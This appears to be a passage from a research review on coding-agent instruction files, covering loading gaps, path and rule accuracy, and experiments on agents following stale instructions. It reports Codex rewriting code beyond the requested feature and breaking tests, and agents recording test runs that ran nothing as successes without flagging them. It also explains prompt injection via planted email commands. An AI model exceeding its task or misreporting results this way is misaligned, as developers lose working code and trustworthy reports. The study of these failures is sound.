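One developer uses Codex and another uses Claude Code, in version 2.1.277 or later. Both have default settings and no personal instruction files. According to the two companies' documentation, this is what loads:

| File | Codex, started in src/core | Codex, started in harbour | Claude Code, started in src/core | Claude Code, started in harbour |
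|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| CLAUDE.md | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| src/core/AGENTS.md | Yes | No | No | No |
| src/web/CLAUDE.md | No | No | No | Once the model works on a file in src/web |

The rule about fares loads in only one of the four cases. If Claude Code writes code that stores fares as decimals, the team may conclude that the model ignores instructions, although it never received the rule.

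The usual remedy is to import AGENTS.md into the main CLAUDE.md, which gives Claude Code the pnpm rule but not the fares rule. To include the fares rule, the team also needs a CLAUDE.md in src/core that imports the AGENTS.md next to it. Alternatively, each developer can change a setting so that Claude Code reads both kinds of file. Zed would load only the top-level AGENTS.md.

Some repositories in Zarzycki's census similarly keep separate content in the two top-level files, so by default Codex users and Claude Code users there work under different instructions.

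### Which losses produce a warning

Most of these losses have no documented warning.

| Loss | Tool | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md skipped because a CLAUDE.md exists | Claude Code | No documented warning |
| File below the starting folder | Codex | No documented warning |
| Import from outside the starting folder | Claude Code | One approval dialog |
| Pattern that matches no file | Claude Code | No documented warning |
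| Text beyond 32 KiB | Codex | No warning, according to Vaughan |
| Subfolder file over its size limit | Claude Code | Nothing documented; the note about the cut goes to the model |
| Rule absorbed into a summary | Claude Code | No documented warning about the rule |
| Subagent that skips CLAUDE.md | Claude Code | No documented warning |

Claude Code prints a line when it finds no CLAUDE.md and loads AGENTS.md instead, which confirms a successful load but doesn't reveal a failed one. By November 2026 it also had a notice titled "Instruction file not loaded" for some failures. Anthropic's *Error reference* had no such message in May.

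An instruction the model never reads is like a misspelled or ignored parameter in conventional software, which some programs warn about and others don't. Since June 2026, Claude Code has warned at startup when a rule for blocking tools names a tool that doesn't exist (Anthropic, 2026). But if a developer misspells a tool's name in a hook, the hook never runs and Claude Code shows no message.

The same kind of check would work for much of the loading process. A harness could report that it skipped an AGENTS.md file, or that a rule's pattern matches nothing in the repository. Misspelled file names are harder to catch than misspelled parameters, which are at least in a file that the program reads. A harness looking for AGENTS.md would not normally open a file called AGENT-RULES.md, and has no reliable way to determine whether it was meant as instructions.

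### Checking what loaded

In Claude Code, the command `/context all` lists the instruction files that loaded at startup. The list omits files from subfolders, but the terminal shows each one's path when it loads. The `/memory` command is easier to misread because it also lists locations where a CLAUDE.md file could go but none exists yet. For a lasting record, developers can attach a script to the InstructionsLoaded event to log which files loaded, when and why. Anthropic added this event in version 2.1.69 on 5 March 2026, according to the *Claude Code Changelog* (2026).

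OpenAI suggests that Codex users ask the model to summarize its instructions or list their sources. This is quick, but the answer is generated text and may leave things out. If Codex truncated a file, the model can't describe the part it didn't receive. Codex's log file is better evidence of what loaded.

Neither a list nor a log can show whether the model used the text. Loading also involves more than copying the file, as *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes. Claude Code 2.1.302 introduces the file with a statement that its instructions override default behavior and that the model must follow them exactly. Codex 0.163.0 puts the file inside a labelled block with no such emphasis.

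A user can roughly check whether CLAUDE.md has any effect by starting Claude Code with `--safe-mode`, which turns the file off, and repeating the task. If the agent behaves the same way, the file probably wasn't responsible. But a single comparison is weak evidence, because an agent's output varies from run to run and, as Anthropic notes, safe mode also turns off skills, saved memories and most hooks.

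No study appears to have measured how often instructions are lost before they reach the model. Public repositories show which files exist, but not which tool people use, which version they have or which folder they start in. *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) checked 612 instruction files for references to code that no longer exists, whether or not any tool still loaded them. Nine were .cursorrules files, a format that the code editor Cursor has dropped in favor of AGENTS.md. Measuring how often instructions are lost would require records of real sessions, which companies could collect from their own developers with the InstructionsLoaded event.

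## How accurate instruction files are, and how they go out of date

A standing instruction can reach the model intact and still be false. In the ferry-booking project, the line "Business logic lives in src/core" would be wrong when written if the folder was called src/domain at the time, and stale if the team renamed the folder later. Checking each line when it is added would catch the first error but not the second, because a stale line was correct when it was added. Somebody has to check it again when the code changes.

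Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, counted both kinds of error in public projects by checking two sorts of statement against the code. A path claim names a file or folder in the project. A dependency rule forbids one part of the code from importing (using code from) another part or an outside library.

The study drew its files from the 36,710 projects in Galster and colleagues' dataset. It included files that coding agents load by default, in five formats, and excluded files under 20 lines and files that only point to another one. This left 3,602 files with at least one path claim, in 3,346 projects. The typical file had 142 lines, and about a quarter of the files first appeared in a commit with a visible trace of an agent.

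### Checking 41,090 paths

A program collected any text marked as code that contained a slash and looked like a path, and rebuilt other paths from folder diagrams. It skipped web addresses, placeholders such as `{name}`, and common build folders. It then searched for each path in a snapshot of the project from early 2026. A path counted as present if it matched the end of a longer one, so `core/fares.ts` would match a file at `src/core/fares.ts`. Ghimire and Damian reviewed 100 of the paths it found, and 99 were correct.

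The program failed to find 2,182 of the 41,090 paths, or 5.3%. Many of these were not mistakes in the file, so the researchers drew a random sample of 180 and looked at each one:

| What the missing path turned out to be | Number |
|---|---|
| A wrong path | 76 |
| Not a path in this repository | 53 |
| A placeholder or example | 20 |
| A misreading by the program | 18 |
| A generated or ignored file | 13 |

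The program's precision, the share of its warnings that are real faults, was therefore 76/180, or 0.42. Multiplying the two figures gives the estimated rate of real errors:

5.3% × 0.42 ≈ 2.2%

The 95% interval runs from 1.9% to 2.6%. Claude Opus 5.5 proposed labels for the sampled paths and cited evidence, but Ghimire checked the evidence and made every final decision.

The same program also checked the READMEs of these projects, which make far fewer path claims (1,857). It failed to find 12.2% of these paths, more than twice the share it failed to find in instruction files. But READMEs often show paths on the user's own machine, and only 29% of a sample of 120 missing paths were real errors. The corrected rate is 3.5% (interval 2.7% to 4.6%). In the 453 projects where both documents name paths, the corrected rates are about 2.1% and 3.3%, which the researchers treat as similar.

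About 98% of the paths in instruction files are right, which is better than would be expected from the literature on stale documentation. But the test checks only whether a path exists, so "Business logic lives in src/core" passes if the folder is there, even if all the business logic has since moved elsewhere. The test also leaves out commands, version numbers and coding conventions, which may well be less accurate.

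### Wrong on the first day, or wrong later

To find out when each error arose, Ghimire and Damian replayed the history of every file commit by commit. Of the 2,182 missing paths, 1,737 had never existed while the claim was in the file, and 445 had existed when somebody wrote the claim. The program was much more reliable on the paths that had disappeared. In the sample, 30 of the 32 such paths were real errors, compared with 31% of the paths that had never existed. Correcting for this gives about 540 real errors that were wrong when written and about 420 that were stale, or 56% and 44%. Without the correction, 80% would appear to have been wrong when written.

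Some of the paths that were wrong when written differed from the real name only in capitalization, such as skill.md for SKILL.md. Others named folders that were planned but never created, and some seem to have been invented. In 27 of the 76 confirmed errors, a file of the same name existed elsewhere in the project, which suggests that something was moved or renamed.

The researchers also followed 44,732 claims that were correct when written, for a median of 1.7 months each. Of these, 1,151 (2.6%) went stale because the path disappeared. Among the stale claims with a known removal date, half had lasted 20 days or less, and about a third had lasted a week or less. This may be because teams write instruction files while they are still reorganizing the code.

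Developers or their agents corrected or deleted 706 of the 1,151 stale claims (61%). About 61% of these repairs came in the same commit as the code change, so about 37% of all stale claims were repaired immediately. Only 8% of repairs came more than 30 days after the change. The remaining 445 stale claims were still in their files at the snapshot, typically 59 days after the path had gone.

Developers fixed 73% of the stale claims in AGENTS.md files, 59% in CLAUDE.md files and 43% in Copilot's instruction files. Claims under headings about structure or architecture went stale about half as fast as claims elsewhere in the file.

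Xu and Wu give dated cases from two large, active projects. Supabase, which makes a database platform, moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, but for 13 days afterwards a skill file still described version 18 and instructed agents to avoid patterns from version 19. For 24 days, an AGENTS.md file in Codex's own repository contained an instruction to update a document that no longer existed. The maintainers eventually corrected both files.

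### Rules that the code already broke

Dependency rules were much harder to collect. A keyword search returned 1,645 candidate sentences, and Claude Opus 5.5 picked out 357 that stated real rules. Only 176 of those sentences could be tested, because many of the others named parts of the system that don't correspond to any folder. Some held more than one rule, so the final list had 184 rules from 115 projects. The model rewrote each rule as a list of the folders it covers and the imports it forbids, and Ghimire reviewed every rewrite. An ordinary program then read the import statements in the code, leaving out tests and examples.

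The program flagged 51 of the 184 rules as broken by existing code on the day developers wrote them. Human review confirmed 33 of these, or 18% of all the rules. Most of the others were false alarms in which the rewritten rule did not match the original sentence or missed an exception. A second reviewer from outside the study accepted 49 of the 51 verdicts, but had seen Ghimire's labels first.

The true share is probably higher than 18%. The researchers checked 40 of the rules that the program had passed, and in five of them found an import it had missed. If the same proportion held across all 129 rules that passed, about 16 more would be broken, though not necessarily from the first day.

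| Rule, shortened | Forbidden imports when written | At the snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Do not import MUI, a library of interface components | 132 | 74 |
| Do not import encoding/json in business code | 107 | 107 |
| hopsworks_common must not import hsfs or hsml | 127 | 124 |
| No dependencies on the legacy folder pkg/og | 21 | 21 |

In 26 of the 33 confirmed cases, every forbidden import was older than the project's first instruction file. Ghimire and Damian cautiously suggest that many of these rules describe the architecture a team wants. The wording sometimes supports this. The file that bans MUI mentions that the team is removing it, and another describes pkg/og as being phased out. Most files contain no such hint, and the import dates don't show whether the author was planning a migration or didn't know about the old code.

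Whether these rules are errors is also debatable. "Do not import MUI" is a sensible instruction for new code in a project that still has 132 old imports to remove. It becomes misleading when an agent takes it as a description of the project, or when the agent sees the old imports and has to guess whether the ban still holds. The 18% is therefore not an error rate in the same sense as the 2.2% for paths. A developer can remove most of the ambiguity by stating which parts of the code don't yet comply.

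Rules that held at first were rarely broken later. The program found only four that held on the first day but were broken by the time of the snapshot. Of the 51 it had flagged as broken at the start, 50 were still broken. Of 7,480 later commits that touched code under a rule, 14 added a confirmed violation. These were 5 of the 1,728 commits with a trace of an agent and 9 of the other 5,752. The rate was 1.8 times as high for commits with a trace of an agent, but with so few cases the data are consistent with anything from no difference to a several-fold one.

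### Why another count is ten times higher

Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, reports much worse figures. The study looked at 452 of the most popular repositories on GitHub on 18 October 2026 and found 269 instruction files that named at least one path. In the median file, 22% of the paths named did not exist in the repository. Pooling the files within each repository raises the median to 27%.

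Most of the contrast with 2.2% comes from definitions. Suppose an AGENTS.md in the top folder of the ferry-booking project contains these five references. By each study's published rules, they would count as follows:

| Reference | Where it is | Gholinejad | Ghimire and Damian |
|---|---|---|---|
| `src/core/` | At that path | Resolved | Found |
| `fares.ts` | src/core/fares.ts | Unresolved | Not counted, no slash |
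| `core/fares.ts` | src/core/fares.ts | Unresolved | Found |
| `dist/index.html` | Created by the build | Unresolved | Not counted |
| `src/legacy/` | Deleted | Unresolved | Missing |

The file has one wrong path. Gholinejad's main measure counts four of five references as unresolved, and Ghimire and Damian's program counts one of three paths as missing.

Bare file names such as `fares.ts` make up more than half of the 2,003 unresolved references in Gholinejad's data. Excluding them, along with build folders and bare extensions, lowers the median share of unresolved references per file from 22% to 9.5%.

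The use of medians does not explain the gap, since 32.5% of references across all files were unresolved, or 18.8% on the strictest reading. The closest comparison is between that 18.8% and the 5.3% of paths that Ghimire and Damian's program failed to find before human review. Much of the remaining difference may come from partial paths like `core/fares.ts`, because Gholinejad's program searched for paths only relative to the top folder or the instruction file's folder.

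Part of the difference may also be real. Gholinejad took the snapshot months later, when the median file was 220 days old, and chose only repositories with over 50,000 stars. Older files have had more time to go stale. But files that went unedited through more commits did not have more unresolved references (the correlation was −0.15), which is evidence against stale paths simply building up.

Gholinejad describes an unresolved reference as a mismatch, not proof that the instruction is wrong, and did not check a sample by hand to see how many were wrong. The other study's precision of 0.42 does not apply here, because it is for a different program with different false alarms. The better estimate of the share of paths that are wrong is 2.2%, at least for files a few months old.

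Counting repositories with at least one error, instead of counting individual references, also gives a higher figure. In Ghimire and Damian's study, nearly 95% of the paths existed, but 28% of projects had at least one missing path. Treude and Baltes flagged possibly stale names of code elements in 23.0% of repositories.

### Files that nobody edits

Researchers often use the share of unedited instruction files as a sign of neglect, because any errors in those files remain uncorrected. Published shares range from 18% to 74%.

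The lowest figure comes from Zarzycki's census, where 18.2% of instruction sets had never changed. A set combines a repository's AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, so an edit to either counts. Counted separately, 20.0% of AGENTS.md files and 32.3% of CLAUDE.md files had only one commit. The CLAUDE.md figure is probably higher because many of those files only point to AGENTS.md and contain nothing to update.

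Ghimire and Damian found that 38% of their files had never changed. They had excluded pointers, but their files had a median of only 67 days of history. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, found one recorded change in 40.4% of 448 files. Their change data came from pull requests that agents had submitted, so it would not include edits that developers committed directly.

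Two higher figures come from studies that counted more than instruction files. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, found that 58% of 6,145 agent configuration files had exactly one commit. Nearly nine in ten were Claude files, which include everything in a project's .claude folder, such as settings and agent definitions. The files had a median age of four months and came from 846 repositories, an average of about seven each. The study did not collect AGENTS.md files.

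The highest figure is also the one whose citation differs most from its source. Xu and Wu write that 73.8% of AI configuration files in 441 company repositories were committed once and never changed, and they offer this as evidence that most instruction files are never updated. The figure comes from a study of private repositories at 27 companies, *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). Only 217 of the 441 repositories contained any confirmed AI configuration, so the percentage can describe at most those 217. It is a share of 1,046 items, which include tool settings, architecture documents, saved commands, skills and agent definitions as well as instruction files.

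The companies' items were also spread very unevenly. The 38 repositories with the most elaborate set-ups averaged 15.8 items each and held more than half of the total. A folder of twenty saved commands that nobody touches counts as twenty unedited items, while a CLAUDE.md edited a hundred times counts as one edited item. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues did not publish a separate share for instruction files or check whether the unedited items were out of date.

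| Share never edited | What the researchers counted | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| 18% (Zarzycki) | AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md as one set | Popular, active public repositories |
| 38% (Ghimire and Damian) | Instruction files, without pointers | Public projects, median 67 days of history |
| 40% (Shanto and colleagues) | Instruction files with one recorded change | Changes in agents' pull requests only |
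| 58% (Madatha) | All Claude, Cursor and Copilot configuration | Public repositories, median file age four months |
| 74% (Denisov-Blanch and colleagues) | All AI configuration, including skills and commands | Private repositories at 27 companies |

These shares are compatible because they cover different files. The share is lowest for the main instruction files of popular projects and highest for all configuration files in a sample of young projects. Private companies may maintain their files less than popular open-source projects do, but testing this would require comparing files of the same kind and age.

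An unedited file can also be accurate if nothing it mentions has changed, and edits to a file can leave stale lines in place. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) describes three such lines from active repositories. The AGENTS.md of pyflow, a program for analysing code, gives `pytest tests/ifds` as the command for one group of tests. Those tests moved to tests/analysis/ifds in July 2026, but the old command remained through two later edits of the file. A stale folder remained in a second project's instruction file through 13 edits, and a stale procedure in a third through four. These cases came from a search for stale lines, so they don't show how common the problem is, but they do show that a recent edit to a file is weak evidence that any particular line is current.

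### The chance of a stale line within a year

Ghimire and Damian's rate allows a rough forecast for a single file. They measured 0.99 stale claims per 100 claim-months, where one claim-month is one claim followed for one month. The median project had nine path claims. If claims go stale independently and at a constant rate, the chance that at least one of n claims goes stale within t months at a rate r is

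P = 1 − e^(−r × n × t)

With r = 0.0099, n = 9 and t = 12, the exponent is −1.07 and the chance is about 66%.

Of the stale claims, 61% were later repaired or repaired at once, so claims go stale and stay stale at 39% of the original rate, and the chance of at least one such claim falls to 34%. The chance that at least one claim goes stale without a repair in the same commit is higher, about 49%, because only 37% of stale claims were repaired that quickly.

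All three numbers extrapolate from a median of 1.7 months of observation to a full year, and the study's own data contradict the formula's assumptions. Claims do not go stale at a constant rate. The researchers' totals imply about 116,000 claim-months of observation, of which the first month of each claim's life can account for at most 38%. At a constant rate, at most 38% of the stale claims would have gone stale in their first month, but 59% of those with a known date did. The rate after the first month must therefore be lower, roughly 0.7 per 100 claim-months or less. Using that rate for the other eleven months lowers the 66% estimate to about 55%.

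Claims also go stale together. When a team renames src/core, every line that mentions it becomes wrong at once. The 1,151 stale claims were in only about 12% of projects, an average of nearly three per affected project. A typical file is therefore more likely to have no stale claims than the formula implies, but a file that has any often has several.

Projects also differ a lot. In the 441 projects that had path claims in both an instruction file and a README, the rate was 1.86 per 100 claim-months, and the formula gives 87% for the year. (The READMEs in those projects went stale at almost the same rate, 1.83.)

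Hardly any of these files had existed for a year, so the data would not show the effects of a large reorganization in month ten or of a maintainer leaving. Someone who wants a figure for their own project would do better to run a path checker on its history than to rely on these percentages.

### Compared with managed infrastructure

Server operators face a similar problem called configuration drift, where machines' actual settings come to differ from the file that declares what they should be. This can happen, for example, when an engineer changes a setting by hand during an outage. Tools for managing infrastructure, such as Terraform, can compare the actual settings with the file and list the differences. The operator then usually changes the machine to match the file.

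A stale description in an instruction file needs the opposite repair, because the code is right by definition and somebody has to change the file. A dependency rule is closer to infrastructure, because the file states what the team intends and the code should change to match. But an agent's harness has no counterpart to the list of differences, so a team can ban a library that the code imports 107 times and still have all 107 imports at the next snapshot.

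Madatha's data allow an indirect comparison with GitHub Actions workflows, a type of conventional configuration file that defines how GitHub builds, tests and releases a project. Only 14% of 24,436 workflows had exactly one commit, compared with 58% of the agents' configuration files. Age explains much of this difference, since the median workflow was 17 months old and the median agent file was four months old. The median workflow had 0.6 commits per month of existence, and the median agent file had 0.4. Among files created since the start of 2024, the medians were 0.75 for workflows and 0.4 for agent files.

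Workflows are therefore edited more, even after correcting for age. One likely reason is that GitHub runs them. If a workflow names a folder that has moved, the run can fail and GitHub notifies someone, whereas an instruction file with the same error loads normally. But the number of edits is a poor measure of how out of date a file is. A workflow may need more changes because the services it uses change often, and Madatha did not check whether either kind of file was correct.

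The evidence on when errors arise is a little more direct, though still weak. An estimated 44% of the wrong paths in instruction files had once been right. At the storage company Yin and colleagues studied, 32.4% of configuration errors arose in systems that had worked before. But those errors were counted only if customers reported them, while wrong paths were counted whether or not anyone had noticed them.

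## What agents do with an outdated instruction

An outdated instruction does harm only when an agent acts on it. Agents usually read the surrounding code before changing anything, so they often have a chance to notice the error first. Experiments published between August and November 2026 suggest that this chance helps less than expected. Agents followed outdated coding conventions almost every time, even when they had noticed that the code didn't follow them. They also tried outdated commands and folders when a task involved them, but usually found the right ones within a few steps.

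### Commands, facts and tool output

Suppose the ferry-booking project's CLAUDE.md contains the line "Report progress with print()", but the team has since moved all its code to logging, which records each message's time and severity. The model receives the line in a user message at the start of the session, but it receives the logging code only as tool output when the agent opens a source file.

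OpenAI trains its models to give tool output less authority than user messages, as a defence against prompt injection, in which somebody plants a command in text that an agent will read. An email might, for example, order an assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) ranked system messages first, user messages second and tool output last. They planted commands in search results and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if the commands were not there. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, similarly treated commands inside tool output as "information rather than instructions to follow" (quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*).

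Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, wrote the ranking as a calculation. The model starts from every possible response and goes through the roles in order: system, developer, user, tool. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that role i's instructions permit, and Bᵢ₋₁ is the set that remains after the higher roles, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not

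A lower-ranked instruction applies only if the model can follow it without breaking a higher-ranked one. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on such conflicts, and its average score across 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.

Xu and Wu use this training to explain why agents obey stale files. Agents treat the outdated line as an instruction, and they give less weight to the code that contradicts it because they receive that code as tool output.

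This is plausible, but the ranking concerns commands in tool output, and source code mostly contains facts. Wallace and colleagues give the example of a web search whose results contain both a planted command and the score of a basketball game. The correct reply ignores the command and reports the score. A line of code that calls the logging library is more like the score. It isn't a command, so it rules out no responses in the formula, and the outcome depends only on the line in CLAUDE.md. A model with no ranking might well obey CLAUDE.md too, because that file contains the only command. The ranking would matter more if the code had a comment such as "always use logging here".

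Another, simpler explanation for Codex is its training. According to *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI's guide to an earlier model, the company trained that model to adhere closely to AGENTS.md. The accounts of training that Xu and Wu cite all come from OpenAI, although half of their runs used an Anthropic model. OpenAI also acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its released models do not yet fully match the Model Spec.

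Xu and Wu also cite *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026), which set rules from different places against each other in 916 runs with nine older models. Rules in project files tied with those in system prompts and user messages, and took priority over rules in tool descriptions. But a tool description explains a tool to the model and is separate from the tool's output, so this result gives little evidence about conflicts between instruction files and code.

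### Forty projects with an outdated convention

For their experiment, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects, each with three to eight modules, a passing test suite, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. Adding the feature required four or five choices, each between two conventions, such as print or logging. In every project the code consistently used one convention and the file prescribed the other. For each of the 16 kinds of choice, the code used one convention in some projects and the other convention in others, so a model's own preference for logging, for example, would not favor either the code or the file overall.

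Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, each did every task twice with the instruction file alone and twice with a remedy Xu and Wu were testing, for a total of 320 runs.

Without the remedy, the agents followed the stale file in 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) and the code in 4.2%. The remaining choices matched neither. Codex followed the file in 93.9% of its choices and Claude Code in 86.4%. Claude Code puts an instruction before CLAUDE.md to follow it exactly. Codex has no such instruction and followed the file at least as often, so the instruction can't be the main reason agents follow stale files.

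Claude Code's final reply mentioned the conflict between CLAUDE.md and the code in 79 of its 80 runs, but most of its choices still followed the file. One reply listed four modules whose logging and other conventions "go against CLAUDE.md". Claude Code had read the code correctly but concluded that the code was at fault. A developer who reads such a reply at least learns about the conflict. Codex mentioned it in only 2 of its 80 replies.

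Claude Code followed the file less than half of the time for two kinds of choice, how to handle money and how to handle configuration. This may be because mixing two ways of storing money in one program can produce wrong amounts, whereas mixing print statements and logging is only untidy.

In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex went beyond the requested feature and rewrote existing code to match AGENTS.md, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. In one project, the code defined the columns of a task board as an enumeration (a fixed list of named values), while AGENTS.md specified plain text constants. Codex replaced the enumeration, so the project's original tests could no longer import it. Xu and Wu restored and ran the original tests, which failed in 17 of the 20 runs with rewrites.

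### A misleading standard compared with no standard

*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) had reported the same obedience two months earlier. The project's written standard, STYLE.md, had ten rules, and the existing code contradicted either four or all ten of them. The agents wrote a series of new functions, receiving each task only after finishing the previous one. In all 39 trials, across two harnesses, they followed the standard over the existing code on every decision where the two conflicted.

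They did so even when the standard was bad. In some trials, it required floating-point arithmetic for money, which can introduce rounding errors. The existing code used whole cents, but the agents switched to floating point. They also adopted four other poor practices from the standard, such as reading the clock without recording a time zone. So they weren't just writing code the way they thought best.

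This experiment complicates Xu and Wu's explanation. STYLE.md was an ordinary project file, not one that a harness loads automatically. The tasks apparently told the agents to reread it. If so, its text arrived as tool output, just as the code did, yet the agents followed it over the code every time. The request to read the standard may have given it some of the user's authority, so the result does not refute the explanation. But it suggests that agents can follow a written rule over contrary code even when the rule is not in the instruction file. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether agents do this because of the rule's authority, its form as prose or the order in which they read things.

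They then compared three versions of the project, with ten trials and more than 1,000 scored decisions for each.

| What the agent had | Decisions in the better form |
|---|---|
| A standard that agreed with the code | 100% |
| No standard, only code in the better form | 33% |
| A standard that required the worse form | 0% |

A misleading standard was thus worse than none, and Mohammadi and colleagues recommend deleting an outdated convention file rather than leaving it in place. But deletion is a poor fix, because agents with good code to imitate and no written rule (the middle row) still chose the worse form two thirds of the time. Correcting the standard would work much better. The percentages depend on the conventions tested, and a few of those, such as capitalization in names, are partly a matter of taste.

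### The one-sentence remedy

Xu and Wu tested a remedy in the user's personal instruction file, which both tools load in every project. They added a one-sentence instruction to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when code and documentation disagree, and to list every inconsistency in the final reply. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%.

| | Claude Code, without | Claude Code, with | Codex, without | Codex, with |
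|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Replies that named a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |

This is a large effect for one sentence, and nobody has to find the stale lines before adding it. Runs with the sentence also took slightly less time. The effect shows that agents can follow the code when an instruction permits it, but it doesn't explain why they ignore the code without that permission.

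The wording probably matters. OpenAI's recommended prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex already tells the model to conform to a codebase's existing patterns and to explain any departure from them. That advice doesn't cover what to do when AGENTS.md prescribes something else. Xu and Wu's sentence addresses exactly this disagreement, which may be why it prevails over a specific line in the project's file. (Conflicts between two instructions are a separate problem.)

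The sentence protects only people whose agents receive it. If one developer adds it to a personal file and a colleague doesn't, their agents will resolve the same conflict in opposite ways. Xu and Wu suggest that vendors put the sentence in their system prompts, which would make agents behave consistently but would also spread any harm it causes.

### When the file is right and the code is old

Xu and Wu's sentence would do harm in projects where the instruction file is newer than the code. Suppose the ferry-booking team decides to store fares as whole cents and adds this rule to the file, while most of the old modules still use decimals. The team wants every new module to follow the file, but the sentence would instruct the agent to copy the decimals.

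Xu and Wu tested only projects in which they had defined the file as outdated, but an agent would have had little way of knowing this. Each pair of conventions appeared in both directions, so some projects combined code that used print with a file that prescribed logging. A project at the start of a move to logging looks the same. The results are therefore a reasonable forecast for planned migrations, where an agent with the sentence would probably stick to the old convention in about nine choices out of ten.

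Whether the sentence helps overall depends on how often the file is right. Let p be the share of conflicts in which it is. If the agents behave as they did in the experiment, the share of correct choices is

- without the sentence: 0.901p + 0.042(1 − p)
- with the sentence: at most 0.086p + 0.914(1 − p)

The two are equal when p is about 0.52, or about 0.49 if none of the remaining choices with the sentence followed the file. So the sentence helps when the code is right in more than about half of the conflicts, assuming both kinds of mistake are equally harmful.

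When the code and the instruction file disagree about a path, the code is right by definition, but when they disagree about what to import, the file may often be more reliable. Many of the dependency rules that existing code already broke probably describe the architecture a team wants, as Ghimire and Damian suggest. In the project that bans MUI, an agent given the sentence could take the old MUI imports as the convention and add another.

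Mohammadi and colleagues also ran some trials in which the rules were good and the existing code was worse. In those trials, the agents followed the rules and wrote better code than they would have by imitating the existing code. Mohammadi and colleagues did not test Xu and Wu's sentence, but it would presumably have led the agents to copy the worse code.

A team can reduce the risk by describing the migration in the file. "Old pages still import MUI; do not add new imports" describes the code accurately, so the sentence should have no disagreement to override, though Xu and Wu did not test such lines. The sentence's request to list inconsistencies is useful whether the documentation or the code is right. A cautious team could keep only that request and let a person decide which to change.

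### Three stale lines from real projects

Conventions are only one kind of outdated instruction. Mehtiyev and colleagues tested how agents handle the three stale lines they had found in active repositories, each of which names an outdated path:

- The test command in pyflow, `pytest tests/ifds`.
- A procedure in aghub, a project written in the language Rust, for adding support for a new agent. It places the new code in a folder that has moved to another package. A second instruction file in the repository already gave the new location.
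- A description in cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, of the file that holds a certain interface. The interface is now in a different file.

The researchers planted 22 small bugs in these projects and asked Claude Code to fix them. They ran every task with the stale line, with a corrected line and with no line, using Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for 732 runs in total. The code and bug reports were the same in all three versions.

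| Line | Runs that used the old path: stale | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The task largely determined whether an agent used the stale path. Every fix in pyflow ended with running the tests, so nearly every agent ran the outdated command. In aghub, vague bug reports led agents to the old folder in 39 of 40 runs. When the report named the faulty function, this fell to 16 of 40. No agent in cog looked for the interface whose location was wrong, but none of the six bugs there required it, so this result doesn't show that wrong locations are harmless in general.

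Agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whether they had the stale or the corrected line. The clearest sign of extra work was in pyflow, where Sonnet used a median of 7.8 tool calls with the stale command and 5.8 with the corrected one. Even this difference is tentative, because it is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Haiku's runs varied too much to show any effect, and the other two lines caused no detectable extra work overall. In aghub, the stale procedure seemed to add about two calls when the bug report was vague, but this comparison was exploratory.

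Deleting an outdated line again helped less than correcting it. In pyflow, Sonnet needed 7.8 calls when the file gave no test command, because it first had to find out how to test the project. That was no fewer than it needed with the stale command. In aghub, some agents guessed the old folder from the code's layout, even though no instruction mentioned it.

### Test runs that tested nothing

In pyflow, when a command named a missing folder, its failure was often invisible. Such a command should be the easiest stale line to notice, because it fails as soon as an agent runs it. Pytest, the program that runs the tests, found no tests and exited with an error, but the agents had sent its output through `tail` or `head`, which trim long output to the last or first few lines. When two commands are joined this way, the shell normally reports only whether the second one succeeded. Since `tail` had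 worked, Claude Code recorded a success.

In 64 of the 80 runs with the stale command, at least one such call ran no tests, and Claude Code flagged none of these calls as errors. The output still showed the problem if the agent read it, and in all of Sonnet's runs it included a message that the folder did not exist. Haiku discarded error messages altogether in 16 of the 38 runs in which it used the old path. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check of the finished fix tested nothing.

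The agents' habits turned an explicit error into something close to a silent failure. This did little damage here because the bugs were small and the agents usually tried again. With a harder bug, an agent that accepted the apparent success could deliver a fix that no test had checked. Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest, but did not test, the shell option pipefail, which makes the joined command fail if any part of it fails. Pipefail would not bring back error messages that the agent had discarded.

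Agents reached the correct tests or folder in 130 of the 133 runs that had used an old path, typically two calls after the first attempt. But they mentioned the outdated path in only 21 of the 133 final replies, and never proposed correcting the line. No agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs.

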